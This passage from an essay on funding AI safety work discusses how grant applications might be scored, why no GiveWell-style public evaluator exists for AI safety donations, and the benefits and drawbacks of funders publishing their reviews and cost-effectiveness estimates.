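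One grantmaker answered that applicants would try to maximize their scores. If a fund counted meetings with politicians, for example, advocacy groups would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe thinks a fund can deal with this by also scoring the quality of meetings, just as a good restaurant inspection is hard to pass with a dirty kitchen.

The inspection comparison is too favourable to Green-Lowe, because people know that dirty kitchens cause illness. He himself points out that a malaria funder can watch infection rates and learn which grants worked, while an AI funder gets almost no such feedback. Written scores would help a fund treat similar applicants alike, and applicants would know what to aim for. But someone would still have to decide how many points to give a meeting with a senator compared with a research paper, and no results would ever show that the weights were wrong.

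Green-Lowe also argues that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's microdooms to the nearest factor of ten don't know enough to pick individual projects. He says they might as well fund every plausible project in the best category, which he believes is advocacy. But they would need the same kind of estimate to choose the category, and a mistake in that choice would affect far more money. He has an obvious stake in the argument, though that doesn't make his complaint about missing explanations less accurate.

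### Attempts at a GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell publishes its reasoning and cost-effectiveness models, so a donor with $500 can see why it recommends a charity. In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone did the same for AI safety. People who worked for funders replied that nobody did, and most of them doubted that anyone could do it with similar rigour.

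One difficulty is that estimates go out of date. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a study GiveWell relies on took eight years, while a line of alignment research can go out of fashion in a few. An election can change the value of a group that works with one party. Donors also disagree about basic questions, such as how much future people matter. Neel Nanda suggested publishing separate estimates for different worldviews, so that readers could use the estimate for the worldview closest to their own.

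There are social reasons too. Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, observed that people in a small field hear about one another by word of mouth, and that criticising colleagues in public takes a thick skin. Large funders already have their money and gain little by exposing their reasoning to attack. Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

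A few people have tried anyway. Nuño Sempere built some rough models in 2021. Someone else spent about 20 hours on a comparison meant to cover more than 50 organisations. They ended up with six that wanted donations, and didn't know how to rank them. By April 2026 Manifund had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others planned.

The discussion that Trazzi started also shows how publishing an estimate can expose its errors. Michael Dickens had compared ordinary animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat the interests of animals, and warned that he had made up many of the inputs. Within a few hours, someone who knew the project replied that it had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed. If the rest of his calculation was right, the test was about ten times as cost-effective as he had estimated. A funder who had kept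 the same calculation private might never have found the error.

Small donors have the most to gain from published reviews. They mostly see projects that the large funders haven't fully funded, and they can't tell whether those funders found a serious flaw, ran out of money or never received an application. If they guess wrong, they will either pass over good projects or fund some that better-informed people rejected for good reason.

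Publishing every review would have drawbacks, however. A frank paragraph about a weak manager could end that person's career, and reviewers who expected to be quoted would write less frankly. Some reviews contain confidential information about companies or politicians. If everyone read the same large funder's opinion before forming their own, that funder's mistakes would spread to the rest of the field, and small donors would no longer provide a second opinion.

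Funders could publish much of the useful information without the personal details. A fund could say whether it rejected a project for its quality, its subject or a lack of money, and could release its estimates with their assumptions. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. If it also made predictions for rejected projects and published both sets two years later, outsiders could check how well it predicts what projects will produce, though not how well it predicts how much good they will do.
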